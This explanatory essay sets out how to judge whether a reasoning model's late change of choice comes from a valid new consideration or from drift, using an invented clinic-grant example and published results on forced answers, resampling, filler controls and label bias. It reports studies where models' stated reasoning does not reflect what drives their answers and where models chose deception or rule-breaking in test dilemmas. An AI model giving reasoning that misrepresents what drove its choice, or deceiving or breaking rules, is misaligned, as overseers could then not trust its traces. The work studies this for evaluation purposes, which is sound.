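# How to judge whether a model's reasoning found a new consideration or merely drifted

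## What a late change of preference is, and what would make it an improvement

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The option it then picks, or says it prefers, is its choice. Usually the trace and the choice agree from early on. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), researchers stopped traces after each step and required an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed in about half of the examples, and in the rest it mostly changed only a few times. Occasionally, however, a trace favors one option for most of its length and the model then picks the other. That switch is a late change. Anyone who has to act on the answer will want to know whether the model found something relevant that it had not yet counted, or whether the text shifted its choice without adding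 a reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Anyone can record, count and study a language model's choices without deciding whether the model evaluates anything subjectively.

### Two traces about a clinic

In an invented case, a charity has money for one grant and asks a model where it should go. Grant A would renew an existing clinic's funding, and Grant B would pay for a new clinic in another district. The prompt includes the charity's aim of getting treatment to as many patients as possible over the next year. It also includes the existing clinic's good record and the fact that the other district has no clinic. A paragraph about premises mentions that the existing clinic's lease ends in four months, but not whether the landlord will renew it.

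The charity runs the prompt twice. In both traces, the model leans toward A for most of its reasoning and ends on B. In the "lease" trace, it writes near the end that the lease runs out in four months, so a renewed grant might pay for a clinic with no building. In the "signal" trace, it writes at about the same point that a bold choice would send a stronger signal, but it doesn't name anyone who would receive the signal or any patient who would benefit from it.

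### How a trace is written

A language model works in small steps. At each step it takes in all the text so far and produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The token joins the end of the text, and the longer text is the input to the next step. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's prompt, M is the model and ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. (Models do keep a cache of earlier calculations, but it holds nothing that they could not work out again from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. What stands on the board settles how she can go on, but it need not record the sums she did in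 her head, and she may use marks that mean something only to her.

Every sentence in a trace becomes input to all that follows, whether or not it is a good reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that deleting the reasoning flipped at most 20% of answers for 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, so most of those answers did not depend on it. Replacing the reasoning with an incorrect version flipped more than half of every model's answers on a task about anachronisms, even though this was the task where reasoning improved accuracy least. The models therefore followed bad reasoning even when they could answer without any.

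Text with no content can change a model's answers. An experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used a model that researchers had fine-tuned on partly harmful data, which shifted its answers on a measure of self-interest by 23 percentage points. When the model first wrote 256 tokens of its own reasoning, the shift shrank to 5 points. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated stock sentence, the shift shrank to 15 points, so filler had a little under half the effect of real reasoning. The researchers added this comparison after seeing their data, and it covers only one model, so it shows that the effect can occur but is weak evidence of its usual size. Reasoning with real content can also have no effect, because the model's later computation may not use it, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes.

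### Four senses of "new"

An improvement, on the ordinary understanding, rests on something new. The word has at least four meanings here, and different checks address them.

| The lease fact is new because... | What can establish it |
|---|---|
| the model had not yet written it in this trace | locating the change in the text |
| the model's computation had not yet used it | testing what caused the change |
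| the model's other traces do not contain it | comparing independent traces |
| the people concerned did not know it | asking human experts |

A model can use a fact before writing about it. The lease fact was in the prompt from the start, so it could have influenced the model long before the word "lease" appeared in the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity, and compared them with a second model that saw only the text. On easy recall questions, the probes could predict the answer well before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the probes and the text-only model gained accuracy at nearly the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in their rates of gain was 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one. These were exam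 questions with known answers, and the probes detect which answer is coming, not which considerations led to it. Anthropic's work on its Claude models comes closer to detecting considerations. It describes internal patterns for single concepts, such as "France", that causally affect how the model performs on reasoning tasks, so a concept can affect the model's reasoning whether or not the model writes the word.

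For judging a late change, "new" has to mean that the computation had not yet used the consideration. The lease can be new in this sense even if everyone at the charity already knew about it. A consideration gains nothing from being absent from the model's other traces, and if it appears in many of them, that counts in its favor.

### Where a preference comes from

Economists usually take a person's preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from*, try to explain them. Each option has properties, and at any time only some of these matter to the agent. Call the set that matters M, the agent's motivational state. The agent also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. Then

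the agent weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if {the properties in M that x has} ≥ {the properties in M that y has}.

Their example is a choice of cakes. An agent ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. While only sweetness matters to her, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that is not sweet. Once health matters to her too, she prefers the healthy one. Her preference has reversed, although she still weighs these combinations the same way.

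This can happen without new information. In an earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Dietrich and List describe a voter who always knew where the parties stood on religion but only later began to care about it. The lease fact could likewise have been in the prompt from the start without affecting the model's preference until later. A property can also stop mattering to an agent who still knows everything she knew before.

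*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) includes a special case in which each reason has a positive or negative number and the agent prefers the option with the higher total. Suppose the model starts with two reasons, to which I have assigned invented numbers. The existing clinic's record adds 3 to option A's total, and the lack of any clinic in the other district adds 2 to option B's.

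| What happens late in the trace | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | A |
| "May lose its building" begins to count, at −2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| "Sends a stronger signal" begins to count, at +2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| The weight of the record falls from 3 to 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| The record stops counting | 0 | 2 | B |

Four different events lead to B, and someone who sees only the two choices cannot tell which of them occurred. As a useful first approximation, finding a consideration adds a property, while drift changes the weights without adding anything. This goes beyond Dietrich and List, who treat the weighing relation as the stable part of an agent. They contrast their model with one by de Jongh and Liu, in which preferences change only when the agent's priorities do. The approximation also does not distinguish the lease from the signal, since each of those rows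 adds exactly one property.

They differ in whether the added property ought to count. Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that explain a preference from those that justify it. A policy maker may favour invading an oil-producing country because oil would become cheaper, which explains the preference but does not justify it. Similarly, the sentence about a signal may well have moved the model to B, but it does not justify the move if the aim is to treat patients.

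In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella even though the walker doesn't value or dislike rain for itself. He wants to stay dry, and because it is raining, an umbrella will help. Likewise, the charity cares about the lease only because patients may lose their clinic. A consideration can therefore be either a property that counts in itself or a fact about the world that changes what an option is likely to bring about. Someone who offers a fact of this kind needs to explain how it leads to something that matters. The lease trace includes such an explanation, from lease to building to patients, but the signal trace does not. A signal would have been a good consideration if the charity had said that donors were watching and would pay for more treatment.

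### Improvement and drift

A consideration is a fact or feature of the case that counts for or against an option. It is valid if it is true and bears on the task the model was given. An improvement is a late change caused by a valid consideration that the model had not counted before and that is strong enough to justify the switch. Drift is a systematic shift in the model's choice that no newly counted, valid consideration explains.

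Validity and weight are separate conditions. Dietrich and List draw a matching distinction between the properties an agent ought to attend to and the ways it may permissibly weigh them. Suppose the late sentence had said that the new clinic would have better parking. That may be true and slightly useful to patients, but it would justify only a small movement towards B, not giving up the clinic with the good record, so the rest of the movement would still need explaining.

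Drift must also be systematic, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance. The signal trace is a case of drift only if similar text pushes the choice towards B more often than chance would.

These definitions are hardest to apply when reflection rightly corrects the weighing. The model might move to B with no new fact, writing that it had given the existing clinic's record too much weight. It may be right, but it is considering the same properties as before, so by the initial distinction above this would be drift. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change an agent's weighing relation, though they observe that much of moral philosophy consists of arguing about weights, and that an agent may have the right reasons and weigh them wrongly.

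Most corrections of this kind have a reason that one can state. The model may have counted the record twice, once as a sign of quality and once as a sign of low risk. Or the record may come from years when the clinic had twice the staff. Facts like these are also considerations, because they affect how much another consideration should count, and a reviewer can check them just as they can check the lease. If a model drops a figure after finding that it misread it, the misreading is also a consideration that a reviewer can check.

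The remaining case is a change of weights for which the trace contains no reason and no reader can supply one. Under the definition, this is drift even if the new weights are better. That is a real drawback, since experienced people often weigh things well without being able to say how, and a model might too. But a reviewer who sees only that the weights have changed has no reason to examine, and so can't tell whether they changed for better or worse.

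### Three questions to keep apart

Judging a late change of preference involves three questions: whether the choice changed, whether the stated consideration changed it, and whether the change was for the better. Answering yes to one does not answer either of the others.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* (2026) covers 71 pairs of traces in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Excluding the final attribution of the answer, the written reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answers agreed. In most of these models, then, the answer could reverse while the stated reasons barely changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer.

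A change can also be an improvement when no consideration caused it. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by crediting a colleague. The models chose honesty more often when they reasoned first, and more often still when they reasoned for longer. To test whether the content of the reasoning explained this, the researchers removed the decision from each trace and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were right about 97% of the time when the trace ended in honesty and about 53% when it ended in deception. That is 75% on an even mix, so the traces did carry information, but nearly half of the deceptive decisions followed reasoning that seemed to favour honesty. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to the model's internal activity also flipped deceptive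 answers far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the effect does not come from the content of the reasoning alone, and that producing deliberative text also tends to move a model from less stable answers to more stable ones. To the extent that they are right, this is drift towards honesty, which most people would welcome, but the same mechanism could not be relied on to favour the better of two clinics.

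Both traces in the charity example changed from A to B, as the record shows. Experiments on the traces are needed to tell whether the sentence about the lease or the one about the signal caused the change. Judging whether B is the better grant requires other evidence: the validity of the consideration for the task, convergence across independent traces, stability under further reflection, endorsement in a fresh context, agreement among human experts, and consistency when the same consideration comes up in other cases. The sentence about the lease could have caused the change, and B could still be the wrong grant if the landlord was always going to renew.

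## Finding where the preference changed and how much of it is noise

Both of the charity's traces ended on Grant B. Before asking why the model's preference changed, the charity needs to know how often the model picks B anyway and where in each trace the change happened. To find out, it first runs the original prompt many times. Next, it cuts each trace at regular points and requires an answer at each one. It then has the model continue reasoning many times from some of those points, and plots the share of continuations that end on each grant. Getting answers and continuations from a cut trace requires a model that accepts an unfinished trace as input, as the open-weight models in the studies below do.

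### How often the choice differs anyway

A model usually picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The noise floor is how often the choice differs between repeated runs of the same prompt. If a share p of runs end in A and the rest in B, two runs picked at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

The charity runs its prompt 20 more times and gets A 15 times and B 5 times. With p at 0.75, two runs disagree about 38% of the time. About a quarter of runs end in B, so a single B needs no special explanation. Two in a row would occur about once in 16 tries.

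These runs should use the same settings as the original traces, including temperature, which controls how often the model draws less likely tokens. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb et al., 2026) found that a higher temperature spread a model's continuations over more answers and delayed the point at which one answer became dominant.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives a single trace, so it doesn't show how close the choice was. That trace may also be atypical. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked a model playing a simple grid game whether a key lay in the next square, using positions chosen to study the model's failures. Greedy answers were right 67% of the time, while the most common of ten sampled answers was right 97% of the time. On three other kinds of question, the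 two methods differed by about three percentage points or less.

### Forced answers

A forced answer is the choice a model makes when its reasoning trace is stopped at some point and it has to answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) collected forced answers from five open-weight models on two multiple-choice datasets, GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions on many subjects. They divided each trace into tenths by token count and gave the model the first tenth, then the first two tenths and so on, each time adding text that closed the reasoning. They then measured the probability of each answer letter as the next token, which gives the probability of every forced answer at that point in a single pass. If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities,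 a reviewer has to sample the forced answer repeatedly.

Accuracy rose as the models received more of their own reasoning, from 31–42% with none to 49–73% with all of it on GPQA Diamond. Random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by at most about four points on either question set, and reasoning from another question mostly lowered it. Shuffling the words of the real trace preserved some of the gain, up to 11 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trace's content about the specific question.

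But between 7% and 11% of the GPQA answers were right without reasoning and wrong with it. As they reasoned, the models grew more confident in both wrong and right answers. By the end of the trace, all but one were almost equally confident in both, so a model's confidence in its final choice is poor evidence that the choice is good.

In the last tenth of the trace, the favored letter still changed on 12% to 30% of GPQA questions, depending on the model. Some of these changes had nothing to do with the question. Qwen3-8B used a formatting command for boxed answers in 27% of its traces. After those traces, its forced answer on GPQA was "A" 82% of the time, compared with 17% after the others. The charity's options are also labelled A and B, so it should repeat the test with the labels swapped. It should also check how much probability falls on tokens that are neither label. For Qwen3-8B, that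 share was about a quarter by the end.

The wording that closes the trace could also matter. Ballon and colleagues tried two versions with the Qwen models on exam questions, one mentioning the user's limited time and one simply ending the reasoning, and got similar patterns. But in a choice between a proven clinic and a new one, a hint of hurry might favor the safer-looking option, so the plain ending is the better default, with a second wording as a check.

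Cutting a 1,500-token trace into tenths leaves 150 tokens between cuts, which is several sentences and too coarse to single one out. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* cuts after every sentence, but many forced answers then flip and flip straight back. One small model, Qwen3-4B, switched 3.6 times per multiple-choice question on average. Counting only answers that held for several sentences in a row reduced the average to 0.6. That filter suits most purposes, but a rule that requires the same answer for three sentences will miss a switch in the last two.

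### Following a preference through a trace

Okcu and colleagues forced answers at finely spaced points in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b as it played a grid game. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each turn, it wrote a trace and then chose one of four moves. The researchers cut the traces of 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each, usually about 20 tokens apart, and recorded the probability of each move. They defined commitment as the earliest cut after which the favored move never changed.

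The median decision reached commitment about halfway through its trace. Before that point, the favored move had changed six times on average. The model settled gradually, with the chance of a change by the next cut falling from 13% in the first tenth of the trace to 2% in the last. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the favored move still changed later 9% of the time. A researcher can therefore identify commitment only from the complete trace.

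The forced answers are also noisy. Adding a neutral sentence that named no move changed the favored move at 9.6% of the cuts tested. A charity that sees one forced answer flip from A to B should consider that the flip may be noise before looking for a reason.

For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions about its current surroundings at each sentence: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The favored move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So the model rarely changed its move because it had corrected a mistake about these facts. It may still have noticed something the questions didn't cover, such as a shorter route.

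### Resampling

A forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop, but its reasoning may be leading to a different answer. In another experiment, Ballon and colleagues gave the larger gpt-oss model unfinished traces that had led the smaller one to wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. The larger model was right 18% of the time when it had to answer at once and 61% of the time when it could continue reasoning first.

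Resampling measures how likely the reasoning is to reach each choice from a given point. The reviewer cuts the trace there, generates several new continuations and counts the choices they reach. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did this every 16 tokens with 16 continuations each time, which means roughly 1,500 continuations for a 1,500-token trace. A reviewer can generate fewer by using forced answers to find the stretch where the choice seems to change, then resampling at a few points around it.

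The charity resamples each trace at five points, with 20 continuations from each. The table gives the number that chose A.

| Where the charity cuts the trace | Lease trace | Signal trace |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 16 | 16 |
| Halfway | 16 | 14 |
| Just before the late sentence | 15 | 12 |
| Just after the late sentence | 4 | 10 |
| Just before the final answer | 4 | 8 |

If we plot the share choosing A against position in the trace, the line for the lease trace is flat, drops steeply, then is flat again. The line for the signal trace slopes down all the way.

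Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a measure that puts a number on this difference. Let J be the change in the shares from one cut to the next, which with two options is just the change in A's share, and let K be the number of steps between cuts. The measure is

(ΣJ)² / (K × ΣJ²)

The measure equals 1 when the movement is spread evenly over the K steps and 1/K when it all happens in one step. The lease trace has changes of 0, 0.05, 0.55 and 0, which gives 0.30, close to the minimum of 0.25. The signal trace has four changes of 0.10, which gives 1.

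### How many samples are enough

Small samples can produce either shape by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares reasonably compatible with a count. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals, and the comparisons use Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts.

| | 4 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Interval when 75% of samples choose A | 19% to 99% | 51% to 91% |
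| Smallest fall that is significant at the 5% level | from 4 to 0 | from 16 to 9, starting at 16 |
| Chance of detecting a true fall from 75% to 25% | 10% | 83% |

Three A's in four samples could come from a model that nearly always picks A or from one that usually picks B. A reviewer who used four samples at each cut would miss nine out of ten changes as large as a fall from 75% to 25%. With twenty samples, the reviewer would catch most changes of that size but not small ones.

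In the lease trace, the fall from 15 to 4 is too large to be explained by sampling noise. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap this wide would appear in about 1 in 800 comparisons. The charity looked at four steps and picked the largest, and adjusting for that raises the chance to about 1 in 200.

The signal trace needs a different test because each step is a fall of only two, which is too small to distinguish from no change with 20 samples. This includes the fall from 12 to 10 across the signal sentence itself. All four steps go the same way, though, and a Cochran–Armitage test for a trend across the five points gives about a 0.4% chance of a slope this steep if the share had never moved. So the choice did shift over the trace as a whole, but the charity cannot say at which sentence.

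### Why "wait" does not mark the place

Models use phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" so often that they don't reliably mark where the preference changed, although searching the trace for them would be much less work. In an example from Ballon and colleagues, a model comparing the densities of planets begins five sentences with "Wait" in the first tenth of its trace.

Such phrases also tend to come after the model has already committed. In the grid game, words related to checking were 3.7 times as frequent after commitment as before it. Okcu and colleagues also looked in the trace for a sentence stating the move, and found such a sentence in 753 decisions. The forced answer had nearly always settled before that sentence, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

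Uncertainty about the next token is no better a guide. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines one long mathematical trace, with 16 completions sampled from each line break. Of the ten points picked for high token uncertainty, six lay in the final stretch, where every completion already reached the right answer and the model was uncertain only about wording. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a model can be uncertain about the next token after its answer is settled.

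Human annotators or a second model acting as a judge can instead read for meaning, marking the first sentence that favors the new option and the first that mentions the consideration offered for it. They should do this without seeing the resampling results, so that the curve doesn't influence where they look. A judge model's labels also need checking against human ones. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b label the function of about 141,000 sentences and compared its labels with their own on 152. The model was right 91% of the time when it labelled a sentence as a conclusion or answer, but only 32% of the time when it labelled one as checking, which is the label a reviewer would most want for finding a change of mind.

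### Sudden and gradual changes

The lease curve looks like a discovery and the signal curve looks like drift, but either cause can produce either shape.

Any trace that ends on the less common choice must shift toward it at some point. If a trace starts with 75% for A and ends on B, it has to lose that support along the way, while other traces gain it. These changes balance out because the share at a cut is an average over all the ways the trace might continue, so the average share at the next cut must be the same. A trace may lose support for A at a valid new fact or at a word the model happened to draw.

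A sentence that gives no reason can cause a steep drop. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to unfinished traces in which the model seemed to recheck the grid and called its second-choice move correct without explaining why. When the move it eventually made had a probability below 0.7, the forced answer always switched to the suggested one. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A gradual slope can come from good reasoning, since a model that works through travel times, waiting lists and staffing might find that each favors the new clinic a little.

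When researchers have an answer key, they find that both shapes can lead to right or wrong answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a trace a "rescue" if the right answer takes the lead during reasoning and keeps it to the end, and an "escape" if the right answer leads at first but has lost the lead by the end. Without the key, a rescue and an escape can look identical. In the grid game, 182 of the 682 changes went from a worse move to a best one and 161 went the other way, so a change was almost as likely to lose a best move as to find one. The same patterns of internal activity were more common at these changes in both directions.

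The charity has no answer key, but resampling has narrowed the search in the lease trace to the few words between the third and fourth cuts. It has found no such passage in the signal trace. The final choice in that trace is also less settled than it appears from the record, because 8 of 20 continuations sampled just before the answer still chose A.

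## Ruling out length, wording and other irrelevant causes

Resampling narrowed the change in the lease trace to a few words. Those words introduce the lease, but they also make the trace longer and give the model new phrases to continue from. A reviewer finds out which of these matters by repeating the run with only one feature changed.

| Control | What the reviewer does | What happens if the content caused the change |
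|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replaces the late passage with text of the same length that gives no reason for either option | The change disappears |
| Other reasoning | Replaces the passage with equally long reasoning on another subject | The change disappears |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt or the passage but keeps every fact | The change remains |
| Swapped options | Exchanges the order and the labels | The change remains and follows the grant, not the letter |
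| Irrelevant detail | Adds a sentence about, say, the weather | The change remains |
| Token budget | Lets the model write less or more before it answers | The change remains if the model still reaches the consideration |

Filler and other reasoning can give different results, as they did in Ballon and colleagues' exam experiments. A reviewer with time for only one should use filler written in ordinary prose, because it resembles the real passage but adds no arguments.

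### Subtracting the control

The effect of a passage is the change with the real text minus the change with the control:

effect = (share choosing B after the passage − share before it) − (share choosing B after the control − share before it)

When both versions continue from the same cut, they start from the same share, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the control alters the prompt, it may start from a different share, and the reviewer has to measure the shares before and after for both versions.

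The charity keeps each trace up to the late sentence and replaces everything from there to the answer with filler of the same length. The filler restates facts about the two districts but leaves out the lease and does not compare the grants. The charity then samples 20 answers.

| Number choosing B, out of 20 | Lease trace | Signal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the late sentence | 5 | 8 |
| At the end, with the real text | 16 | 12 |
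| At the end, with filler | 5 | 10 |
| Effect of the real text | 11 | 2 |

The lease passage raises the share choosing B by 55 percentage points more than filler does (95% confidence interval about 24 to 73), so length alone does not explain the change. The signal passage raises that share by 10 points more than filler does (95% confidence interval −19 to 37). If the signal passage and the filler were equivalent, a gap at least this large would appear in about three out of four comparisons.

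Filler accounts for half of the signal trace's rise from 8 to 12, but the charity cannot conclude that the signal passage has no effect. It would need about 390 answers with each text to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 60%.

### Content and length

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this kind of comparison on moral choices. The scenarios put a model in a role where breaking a rule would bring a benefit. In one, a hospital administrator has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, although a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that covers three jobs, including the administrator's own. The model either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, using up to 512 tokens in either case, and then gave a forced answer.

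Compared with the restatement, reasoning lowered the probability of the rule-breaking option by 8 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and by 35 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each result comes from scenarios in which that model had been prone to break the rule. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the token limit in only 8% of runs, so the cut-off itself might have influenced the answer. Reblitz-Richardson therefore cut off the restatements in the same way. This made rule-breaking 3 points more likely after a restatement and widened the gap to 11 points, so the first comparison, which matched only the token limit, had understated the effect of reasoning.

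Another version opened the restatement with a sentence naming the norm at stake, but gave no argument. In OLMo-3, that sentence alone produced about a third of the effect of reasoning, with an interval from 18% to 64%. This is why the charity's choice of filler matters. If the filler had restated the full prompt, it would have mentioned the lease, and the comparison would have measured only what the model's explanation added to that mention.

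The effect persisted after controlling for length, but it was not a response to the particular temptation. When the researcher removed the incentive from the stories, reasoning still reduced rule-breaking by about the same proportion. With reasoning, OLMo-3's rate of rule-breaking was 72% of its rate with filler when the incentive was present and 73% when it was absent. For Llama, the figures were 30% and 32%.

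Reasoning also did not always favor the kinder option. In a separate set of 264 scenarios, an absent person would suffer a loss unless the model openly broke an approval rule. Reasoning made both models less likely to prevent the loss, by 8 points in OLMo-3 and 5 in Llama. OLMo-3 shifted toward following the rule, while Llama shifted mostly toward contacting the person who could approve an exception, which would come too late. A passage can therefore change a choice through its content and still leave the person worse off. These are small models choosing from fixed options, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models.

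### Changing the amount of text

Allowing 64 tokens of reasoning lowered rule-breaking by 21 points in Llama but had no clear effect in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson also raised the limit to 2,048 tokens for 16 OLMo-3 scenarios. In 12 of them, the model made the same choice as it did at 512 tokens, and the other four did not all change in the same direction.

The values a model expresses can also depend on how much it writes. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied the base and tuned versions of five small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. To infer a model's values from short answers, they recorded which action it chose and which values that action served. For long answers, they asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it most preferred, and scored each value by how early it appeared.

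Values inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with values inferred from long ones. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, since the short answers were choices between two actions and the long ones were ordered lists of arguments. Comparing the long answers with each other avoids this problem, and the rankings from 5 arguments agreed less with those from 10 or 20 than the rankings from 10 and 20 agreed with each other. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a list of arguments is not a reasoning trace. Even so, a reviewer who compares a short trace with a long one should allow for some change in emphasis that no new fact caused.

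### Small edits and a change of narrator

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the effect of wording using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or said they needed more information. A fifth model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and the four models made 129,156 further judgements on the rewritten versions.

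The mildest rewrites removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about warm weather. These surface edits flipped 7.5% of judgements. When each model judged the original text three times, its judgements differed on 4% to 13% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits are largely within the noise.

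The two percentages measure slightly different things, though. Self-disagreement counts a dilemma if any of three runs differs, while the flip rate compares one new run with the most common judgement of the three. If there were only two possible judgements, rerunning an unchanged prompt would produce a flip rate of at most two thirds of the self-disagreement rate. The models' average self-disagreement of 8.3% would then correspond to a flip rate of at most 5.5%, so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% was higher than its self-disagreement of 3.9% even before this correction. The charity should calculate the same statistic, from the same number of runs, for its original and edited prompts.

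A study should also measure noise on the specific question it examines. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per question at a low temperature. The models were highly consistent on mathematics, but when asked which emoji belonged with a tweet, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions. A fairly stable answer can also be wrong. On the emoji task, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 gave its most frequent answer was 53 percentage points higher than its accuracy, and for GPT-4o the gap was 39 points.

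Zhang and colleagues treat the values a model expresses as the result of its trained weights, its prompt and its written reasoning. They describe each model by a distribution of answers rather than a single answer. On that view, a reviewer can attribute a shift to the reasoning only by comparing distributions from the same model and prompt.

Rewrites that changed the narrator flipped far more judgements than surface edits did. Rewriting a dilemma as a plain first-person account flipped 21.3% of judgements, and rewriting it in the third person flipped 27.3%. Of the dilemmas, 37.9% were stable under surface edits but flipped under one of these rewrites. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten dilemmas of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But the rewrites also dropped the forum's vocabulary and came with different answer labels, so the flips can't be attributed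 to the narrator alone.

The rewrites changed judgements most often in dilemmas without a clear answer. Across all 11 rewrites, judgements that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 9% for judgements that the other party was at fault. In one such dilemma, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, and three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. After a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

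### The format of the question

Asking a model to reason before answering changes the format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three formats: judgement first, explanation first, and instructions moved to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task. Judgements matched between any two formats only 67.6% of the time. When the explanation came first, the share of judgements that blamed both parties or neither rose from 15.2% to 20.5%.

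Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than any change to the story. Their numbers exaggerate the difference, because they tested format on a sample of 1,200 texts with equal numbers from each of four judgements. In the full set, more than half of the judgements blamed the other party, which is the most stable judgement, so the balanced sample had a larger share of less stable ones. Removing the format and asking for open advice changed 55% of judgements, but a model had to translate the advice into a judgement, and its translations matched human raters only about half the time.

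Models that write a reasoning trace were barely more consistent. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same judgement in all three formats for 69.2% of texts, compared with 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 did so for 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, the version without reasoning. The researchers also tried to vary the amount of reasoning in o3-mini through its effort setting. The model gave the same judgement at low, medium and high effort in 17 of 20 cases, but they found that the setting did not reliably control how much it reasoned. A test that changes a token budget should therefore count the tokens the model writes, where the provider shows them.

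The researchers then had another model label about 9,800 traces for re-checking. They called re-checking strong if it engaged with the case in a way that could have changed the judgement, and weak if the model only hedged. The paper gives two rates of re-checking, 45.8% in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix, without explaining the difference. In the appendix, 28% of traces contain strong re-checking and 57% contain weak re-checking.

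The three models give mixed evidence on whether strong re-checking makes a model's judgements more stable. QwQ-32B had the most weak re-checking, in 72% of its traces, and the highest flip rate, at 22.9%. But Claude and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same flip rates, 18.3% and 18.7%, even though half of Claude's traces contained strong re-checking and only 21.5% of DeepSeek R1's did.

A model's judgements also agreed across the three formats less often when it re-checked in all of them (37.9%) than when it re-checked in none (76.2%). The most likely explanation is that hard dilemmas cause both the re-checking and the disagreement. So a burst of re-checking before a late change suggests a close case, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

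### Labels, order and extra options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of investments labelled A and B and made them choose with a single token, without written reasoning. Some pairs contained the same investment twice, so an unbiased model would give each label the same probability. On an index where 1 means equal treatment, only two models scored above 0.3 and seven scored below 0.02. All twelve had perfect scores when one investment was clearly better in both return and risk, so position matters mainly when the options are otherwise close.

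To remove the effect of position, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and combined the results as log-odds. The log-odds of A is the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The corrected preference for whichever option was originally labelled A is

½ × (log-odds of A in the original order − log-odds of A in the swapped order)

The label's pull has the same sign in both terms, so subtraction cancels it. Suppose a model picks the new clinic 80% of the time when it is option B and 60% of the time when it is option A. The corrected probability for the new clinic is 71%, and the pull toward the letter B is 0.49 on the log-odds scale. A pull of that size would move a model from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%. The signal trace ends near an even split, so label bias could account for its whole effect.

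The researchers also added a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two. This should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The charity can run the same test by adding a grant that nobody would choose.

Label bias can persist even when a model writes out its reasoning. Qwen3-8B, for example, tends to answer "A" after a formatting command. A reviewer who cuts a trace at several points and forces an answer at each one should therefore apply the same correction every time.

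### When a choice should change

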